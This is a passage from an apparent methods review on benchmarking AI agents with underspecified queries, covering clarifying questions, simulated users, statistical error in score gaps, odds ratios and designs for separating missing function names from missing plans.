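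Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. Vague phrases lowered the success rate on TheAgentCompany more than deletions did. Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of the queries with vague phrases in at least one of three runs, compared with 30% of those with deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase is harder to recognise as a gap. AM-Bench's ambiguous goals were also harder to recognise as gaps.

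The rule for divergent queries is questionable because an agent that succeeds in one run of three gives the user a wrong result in the other two, and most users would rather answer a question than take that risk.

The labels also depend on the agents that produced them. On the 31 outcome-critical queries from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% by finding or guessing the missing details. GPT-5.2 also solved all of the divergent and benign queries, as the definitions require, so its runs probably set the labels.

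### What the answers recovered, and at what cost

In LHAW, the agent asks for missing details by calling the tool `ask_user`. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, simulates the user and replies, with access to the original query, the reduced query and the removed details. The agent's instructions include a warning that the task may lack critical information and a mention of the tool, but the agent decides whether to ask.

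The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. The last column gives the total number of questions over 300 runs, estimated from the published averages.

| Benchmark and model | Original query | Detail removed | Detail removed, can ask | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 210 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 480 |
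| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 190 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 140 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 290 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 30 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

Averaged over the models, asking questions recovered a little over half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Opus 4.5 for almost the same gain.

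GPT-5.2's full recovery on SWE-Bench Pro probably overstates how much asking helped. The whole gain comes from the outcome-critical queries. If queries were classed as outcome-critical because GPT-5.2 itself had failed them, some of those failures were bad luck, as with SciSkillBench's difficult items, and part of the gain would have come without answers. Small gains are also unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash passed 7 percentage points more of the tests that check the fix when the tool was available, although it never asked a question.

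Scoring by the best of three runs also understates how much the agent needs to ask. If a missing detail has two equally likely values and the agent guesses independently in each run, it has a seven in eight chance of guessing right at least once.

The next table divides the MCP-Atlas results by the type of missing detail. A query with two missing details can count in two rows.

| Missing detail | Claude Opus 4.5: can't ask / can ask (%) | GPT-5.2: can't ask / can ask (%) |
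|---|---|---|
| Goal | 42 / 73 | 48 / 71 |
| Constraint | 37 / 78 | 33 / 78 |
| Input | 41 / 84 | 35 / 76 |
| Context | 92 / 92 | 75 / 83 |

Missing context did little harm, perhaps because the models could supply the background themselves, but this row covers only 12 queries. Missing inputs hurt much less on SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can often find them by searching the code. GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the queries with missing inputs there without asking for them.

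Pu and colleagues also varied how busy the user seemed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described a user who was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions on MCP-Atlas and its average partial-credit score rose by 26 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and its score rose by 17 points.

### When to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of an answer affects its usefulness, using 84 of the LHAW queries. The researchers removed the tool for asking questions and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the run. On MCP-Atlas, agents that lacked a goal detail solved 40% of tasks if they never received it. They solved 78% if it came a tenth of the way through a normal run, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. When the missing detail was about an input, the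 solve rate fell more slowly, from 46% at a tenth to 36% at the halfway point, compared with 33% if the detail never came. Some of these groups are small, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

Agents that could decide for themselves when to ask for missing details asked late or not at all. Each agent had 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

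Asking before looking at anything doesn't work well either. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Many become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The two findings are compatible if the agent first explores without changing anything, then asks, and only then commits to an approach.

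Tasks with several gaps are much harder. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks in at least one of three runs. When it had to ask, it solved 39% and 9%. The pass rate falls much faster than the quality of the questions because every gap needs an answer. An agent that resolves each of four gaps 60% of the time will resolve all four only 13% of the time.

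Newer models ask better questions but still don't recover all the missing details. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind SkillsBench) used 100 projects based on paid freelance jobs. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of projects without asking, 49% after asking and 75% with the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models after asking, with 67%.

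To benefit from an answer, the agent also has to understand it. In a separate test of nine models, the agent still gave a wrong answer for 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

### Simulated users who help too much

A simulated user can make asking look more effective than it is. LHAW gives its main simulator a list of exactly what is missing and instructions to provide it. A vague question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might therefore get the full answer, although a real user may not realise that anything is missing. For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues added stricter rules that forbid the simulator from working anything out or explaining how to do the task.

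Other benchmarks control the answers more tightly. In HiL-Bench, a model only matches the question to a list of gaps. The agent gets a prewritten answer if the question fits one, and the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores about 15% on their measure. In SWE-Clar, a supervising model checks each reply for accuracy and scope before the agent sees it.

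Even a simulator that reveals the right amount of information may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more details at once and complained less. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, the model that plays the user in Ambig-SWE, were short, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding.

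*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the user. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real people on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones.

A strict simulator can also be less helpful than a person. The one in Ambig-SWE uses only the written issue and discussion, but the developer who reported the bug could try something on their own computer or say which of two designs they preferred.

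### Details only the user knows

Whether a question counts for or against an agent depends on where the answer is. The table applies this to four examples.

| Missing detail | Where the answer is | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the spreadsheet's header cells | With the user | Ask |
| File that contains a faulty class | In the code | Search |
| Library function that performs a step | In the documentation or the installed library | Search, or write a substitute |
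| The name `get_annotation` in the Pyreverse task | In the hidden tests | Choose any clear name, since the user doesn't know it either |

An agent that asks for the colour has noticed a missing detail that it couldn't work out by planning. If it asks for the file or the function, it is relying on the user for part of the method. This can be sensible in everyday work, because a developer who knows the file can save the agent a long search. But a benchmark of independent planning shouldn't count a success after such an answer the same as a success without one. Its designers could have the simulated user decline questions about method, or they could report those successes separately, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues do for file locations.

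Some details belong in more than one row. If a query doesn't say which attendance file to use, the agent should look in the folder first and ask only if several files fit.

A method can also be part of what the user wants. LHAW's constraints include algorithms and procedures as well as thresholds, which may be known only to the user. The agent should ask about a method when a particular one is required, such as a company's accounting method, but when any correct method will do, asking which one to use makes the user do the planning. LHAW reports both cases in the same row, so the large gain from answers about constraints doesn't show how much of the method the agents could have worked out themselves.

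## What a score gap between detailed and open queries can show

In SciSkillBench, Claude Code succeeded in 157 of 174 runs when the query named functions and in 130 of 174 when it did not, a gap of 15.5 percentage points on the same 58 problems. Chance could explain part of the gap, and the function names may have helped for reasons unrelated to planning. It is also unclear whether an agent with half that gap is better at planning.

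### The gap and its margin of error

For each task, subtract the success rate on the open query from the success rate on the detailed one. With n tasks and differences g₁ to gₙ, the score gap is their average ḡ. Its standard error, in the form Miller recommends, is

SE = √( Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval.

Here n is the number of tasks, not runs, because whatever makes a task hard affects every run of it, so the runs are not independent. In the runs without function names, Claude Code failed 44 times, and 30 of those failures came from ten tasks that it never solved. If every run had had an independent 74.7% chance of success, it would have solved about 98% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with the 83% it did solve.

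The variance of the gap therefore has two parts:

Var(ḡ) = (V + W/K) / n.

V is the variance between tasks in the true effect of the wording, W is the variance between runs, and K is the number of runs per version. Extra runs reduce only the part that comes from W. Wang found that this part is usually the larger one in paired comparisons of models, so repeating runs is worthwhile if the analysis first averages them within each task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, combining pairing with averaging cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

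Huang and colleagues do not report results for each SciSkillBench problem, so the paired standard error cannot be calculated exactly, but the totals and pass@3 scores limit its range. For Claude Code, it is at least 3.2 points. It is at most about 6.5, unless problems that are hard in one wording tend to be easy in the other. Even a standard error of 6.5 gives an interval of roughly 3 to 28 points for the gap, which excludes zero. For GPT-5 in DeepSolver, the standard error is between about 2 and 4 points and the gap is 6.4, so the interval may include zero.

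Treating all 348 Claude Code runs as independent gives a standard error of 4.0 points, which looks reasonable only because two mistakes partly offset each other. Ignoring the similarity between runs of the same problem makes the standard error too small, and ignoring the pairing makes it too large.

The same formula shows how many tasks a benchmark needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% under each wording, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two wordings. With 58 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is 24 percentage points with one run per wording, 16 with three and 11 with an unlimited number. Detecting a gap of 5 points with three runs would take about 610 tasks.

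The interval can also be too narrow for two other reasons. First, tasks may be related, as when several depend on pymatgen and an agent misunderstands that library. Miller recommends treating such tasks as a group, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. Second, the usual formula can give intervals that are too narrow when a benchmark is small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

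The standard error formula fails when a score is 100%. With function names, GPT-5 in DeepSolver solved all 58 problems at least once, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score gives an interval from 94% to almost 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but it takes one right-or-wrong result per task, so it would need to be extended to handle three runs.

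### Why a smaller gap need not mean better planning

Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare between agents with different scores, because an agent that already succeeds in 96% of its runs has little room to improve. The odds ratio avoids this problem by comparing the odds of success, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For Claude Code, the odds are 157/17, or 9.2, with the detailed queries and 130/44, or 3.0, with the open ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.1.

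GPT-5 in DeepSolver succeeded in 164 of 170 detailed runs and 154 of 171 open ones. Its odds of success are 27.3 and 9.1, so its odds ratio is about 3.0, almost the same as Claude Code's.

| Model and system | Detailed (%) | Open (%) | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Search and Debug | 55.8 | 35.0 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 90.2 | 74.7 | 15.5 | 3.1 |
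| GPT-5, Search and Debug | 94.7 | 84.8 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5, Native | 39.5 | 31.2 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5, DeepSolver | 96.5 | 90.1 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

The gap in points and the odds ratio rank the agents differently. GPT-4.1-mini has the largest gap in points but a smaller odds ratio than three of the other agents. GPT-5 has a larger gap in the Native system than in DeepSolver, but less than half the odds ratio.

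The gap in percentage points is better for estimating how many more failures to expect from vague requests, which is about 16 more per 100 runs with Claude Code and 6 more with DeepSolver. The odds ratio is better for judging whether the wording affects two agents equally, provided that a detailed query makes every task easier by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale.

Statistical models of exams use that scale. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply one to coding agents:

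log-odds of success = ability of the model + ability of the harness − difficulty of the task.

They do not model different wordings, but it would be easy to add a term h for the help a detailed query gives. If h is the same for every task, the detailed wording multiplies the odds of success on each task by eʰ. Removing help that tripled the odds would lower a success rate of 50% to 25%, one of 90% to 75%, and one of 97% to 91.5%.

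The more tasks vary in difficulty, the more an odds ratio calculated from totals understates the effect of the open wording. Suppose an agent solves one task in 90% of runs and another in 10%, and that the open wording divides the odds of success on each by three. The success rates fall to 75% and 3.6%, so the average falls from 50% to 39%. The odds ratio for the averages is only 1.5, although it is 3 for each task. It would be better to fit such a model to the results of individual tasks, which avoids this problem.

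The similarity between 3.1 and 3.0 is also uncertain. If the few DeepSolver runs left out of the scores counted as failures, GPT-5's odds ratio would fall from 3.0 to 2.1, because there were only six other failures at Level 0. Even without that change, a rough 95% interval that treats all runs as independent extends from 1.2 to 7.9. The data do not show that the two agents depend equally on function names, but DeepSolver's smaller gap is not a good reason to rank it ahead.

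### Four explanations of a gap

A detailed query may help because it gives the agent a name it did not know or a plan to follow, rules out other valid readings, or keeps the agent away from misleading documentation. Each explanation predicts different failures and calls for a different remedy.

| What the detailed query supplies | What failed runs on the open query should look like | What should close the gap |
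|---|---|---|
| A name | The agent looks for the right kind of function but does not find it, or calls one that does not exist | Adding the name alone, or better search |
| A plan | The agent calls real functions correctly but leaves out a step or does the steps in a wrong order | Adding the steps without names |
| The intended reading | The agent gives a sound answer to a different reasonable question | Stating the goal more precisely, or accepting other valid answers |
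| A way past bad documentation | The agent copies a published example that no longer works | Correcting or withholding the documentation |

More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and a single sentence in a query can help in several ways. In SciSkillBench's Ti3AlC2 task, both versions contain the warning that CHGNet has no built-in method for formation energies. Only the Level 0 query gives the full database call for finding the pure elements, with arguments that restrict the search to stable structures calculated with a particular method. It also includes a reminder to allow for the number of atoms in each structure. An agent that succeeds only at Level 0 may have needed the function's name, the choice of structures or the reminder.

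Some explanations for a score gap imply opposite effects from the same change, such as removing web access. In another task, the agent must find a material's entries in a database of crystal structures. The Level 0 query names the method `get_data_by_id`, while the online documentation contains outdated examples. Removing web access should make agents fail more often at Level 1 if they fail because they don't know the method, but less often if they fail because they copy the outdated examples. DeepSolver's runs without search could provide this test if the results for individual tasks were available.

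A hidden test can be unfair, as when a SWE-bench test requires a function name missing from the open query. This is a special case of the third explanation. Engineers can check for it by judging the rejected solutions without knowing which query produced them.

Ge and colleagues' results also suggest that the query accounts for only part of a task's difficulty. They predicted which SWE-bench Verified tasks agents would solve, first from the problem statement alone and then with information about the code, tests and reference solution added. Accuracy rose from 0.786 to 0.845, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These predictions do not show which features cause the difficulty, so Ge and colleagues suggest building tasks that differ in a single aspect. Paired queries for the same task do this if their texts differ in only one kind of information.

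### Why a small gap is ambiguous too

An agent that scores the same on detailed and open queries may have planned the whole task itself. It may also have reproduced a solution from its training data, without needing the function names or a plan. Or the open query may still contain the plan, as the aspirin query does, so that both versions test whether the agent can carry out instructions.

Agents can also follow a routine from training instead of planning for the task. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in SWE-agent, a harness whose standing instructions set out a plan to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. When the researchers removed this plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still followed much of it and solved only slightly fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to skip reproduction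 or validation, and their scores fell further.

The small score drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small show that both can manage without being told a standard workflow, but not that either can plan an unfamiliar task. The workflow is much the same for every bug, whereas each plan in LongCLI-Bench describes the work for one task.

An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. Without the plan, each of the four models solved 11 to 34 tasks that it had not solved with it. Much of this was chance, but after repeated runs with the standard plan, Liu and colleagues still found 4 to 16 such tasks per model. In the ones they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test of the bug and then repeatedly revise its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly from memory.

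A study should therefore report how many tasks improved and how many got worse, as well as the average. If twenty tasks improve and twenty get worse, the gap is the same as if all forty had stayed the same, even though the detailed wording matters a great deal.

The agent may also ignore the extra detail. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Agents followed the measurable instructions more often than not, but compliance ranged from almost never to consistently, depending on the type of instruction and the agent. A score gap measures the effect of receiving method information, so the gap can be small because the agent did not use that information.

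### Separating names from steps

The most direct way to distinguish a missing name from a missing plan is to write four versions of each query. For the reaction between Na2O and TiO2, they could be:

| | No function names | Function names |
|---|---|---|
| **No steps** | Find the product with the most negative reaction free energy at 600 K, using pymatgen. | The same request, with a note that `GibbsComputedStructureEntry` and `InterfacialReactivity` may be useful. |
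| **Steps** | The same request, with instructions to correct the energies to 600 K, build a phase diagram, model an interface between the oxides and compare the reactions. | The request with both the steps and the names. |

All four versions need the same output format and grader. The next table uses invented success rates to show why the two middle versions matter.

| What the agent needs | Neither (%) | Names only (%) | Steps only (%) | Both (%) |
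|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Steps | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Either one | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both together | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

A benchmark with only the first and last versions would show a 30-point gap in every row. With all four, researchers can calculate the average effects of names and of steps, and the interaction, which is how much the effect of names changes when the agent also has the steps. RExBench comes close to this design, but its step-by-step hints always come with the location hints, so researchers cannot use it to measure the effect of the steps alone.

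With three runs per version, this design requires 696 runs per agent for 58 problems, instead of 348 with two versions. The interaction between names and steps is also harder to measure than the average effect of either. If all four versions are equally noisy and equally correlated, its standard error is twice as large, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many tasks.

Names and steps are also hard to separate completely. In a names-only version of a query, the name `InterfacialReactivity` still suggests the step of modelling an interface, and in a steps-only version, a precise description of that step still gives the agent good search terms for finding the class.

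### Wrong hints and incomplete plans

A deliberately wrong hint can show whether an agent understands why a step is needed, which a correct hint cannot do because the agent can succeed by copying it. For the oxide task, the wrong hint could be to use `ComputedStructureEntry`, pymatgen's ordinary class for computed energies, which does not correct them for temperature. The program would run normally but give a wrong answer. An agent that understood the task would notice that its calculation did not depend on the 600 K in the query.

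Such an experiment also needs a version with a harmless, irrelevant hint of similar length, since extra text can distract an agent even when it is not wrong. Researchers should record whether the agent tried the bad suggestion, noticed the problem and recovered, because the final score combines all three. The experiment would then test for the anchoring that Xu and colleagues suspected in SWE-bench Science.

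Liu and colleagues' experiments with altered plans give related evidence, although their plans were incomplete or reordered rather than wrong. When the plan omitted the reproduction step, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and their success rates fell notably. The omission seems to have led them to skip a useful step they would otherwise have taken. But when the plan moved reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

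The paper's conclusion that a bad plan does more harm than no plan needs some caution, because changing the instructions can disrupt an agent in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 of the 497 tasks after the researchers removed the reproduction step, and in 413 when they only added a request for a summary at the end. A summary should not make a bug harder to fix, so the fall in DeepSeek-R1's score is poor evidence about its planning. Any comparison of queries should count formatting failures separately.

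### Renamed functions and new tasks

Researchers can reduce the influence of memory by giving functions new names. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 830 questions and 4,450 functions with uninformative names such as `function_987`. The agent cannot guess what a function does from its name, so it has to search the functions' descriptions and read their documentation.

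For example, the agent may have to find which employees report to Shelley and what they earn. It can call `function_985` to get Shelley's employee number and pass it to `function_986`, or call `function_987`, which does both steps. The researchers disable the first suitable function that the agent tries, so it has to find the other way.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed runs of five models by cause. In 53% to 66% of failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent did not use it. Only 7% to 14% came from failing to combine functions correctly. These agents had much more trouble finding functions than combining them, but the questions need at most three steps, so the benchmark does little to test longer planning. The models are also old, so the benchmark's design is more useful today than its scores.

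A similar change to a real library would help explain gaps like those in SciSkillBench. Researchers could rename the classes in a private copy of pymatgen and update its documentation to match. Three versions would be better than two: one with the original names, one with new descriptive names, and one with meaningless names. A drop in score from the original names to the descriptive ones would point to memory of the library. The size of any further drop with meaningless names would show how much the agent relies on names to understand what the code does.

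The effect of adding information to remove ambiguity needs to be tested separately, because a clearer question does not help every agent. In runs without disabled functions, when Wang and colleagues added such information, Qwen 2.5's accuracy rose from 64% to 71%, but Llama 3.3's fell from 64% to 54%. A small average gap therefore does not prove that the open queries were clear.

Tasks created after a model's training also guard against remembered solutions, but they do not isolate planning, because a new task often uses new functions whose names the model cannot know. In Agent-Diff, documentation helped much more with Box's recently added hubs than with older features, as we would expect if the models lacked knowledge of the newer feature. A better test would use new problems that require only old, familiar functions, so that the agent would know the functions but could not have seen them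 combined in that way.

### What the agent searched for and tried

Records of what agents did can help explain a gap without new runs. If an agent given the open oxide query searches for a way to model reactions at an interface in pymatgen, it has worked out the step but doesn't know the function name. If it instead goes straight to a phase diagram for absolute zero and never looks for a temperature correction, it has missed a step, and a list of function names might only have hidden the problem.

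The best runs to examine are those on problems that an agent solves with only one of the wordings, such as the six or more that Claude Code never solved without the function names. Each of these problems had three open runs, so there are at least 18 failures to sort into the four explanations. The people sorting them should agree on the categories beforehand and not know which explanation the researchers favour.

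Programs can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues' program assigns each action to a phase, such as reproducing the bug or patching it, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on a sample of 320 actions. It then calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Coverage** is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
- **Order** is the largest share of the planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order.
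- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that are in the plan, the run or both. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

The overall compliance score is the cube root of the product of three scores, for completing the expected phases, adding no others, and following the right order. In one run, the agent reproduced the bug before exploring the code, then patched and validated. It completed all four phases and added none, but only three were in the right order. Its overall score was therefore the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91, even though it failed to fix the bug.

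Compliance measures whether an agent followed a plan and doesn't measure the plan's quality. Successful runs were significantly more compliant than unsuccessful ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, unsuccessful runs were slightly more compliant, though this could be due to chance. The model often skipped reproducing the bug when it was easy and the issue already showed what was wrong, and it followed the plan more closely on hard bugs. Penalising it for skipping that step would treat a sensible adjustment as poor planning.

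To judge plan quality, researchers would need to know which steps a task requires. The oxide task requires correcting the energies to 600 K, but it does not require using `InterfacialReactivity`, because an agent could calculate the same reactions itself. A chemist could list the required steps before seeing any runs, and a reviewer could then check whether the agent took each one, whatever functions it used.
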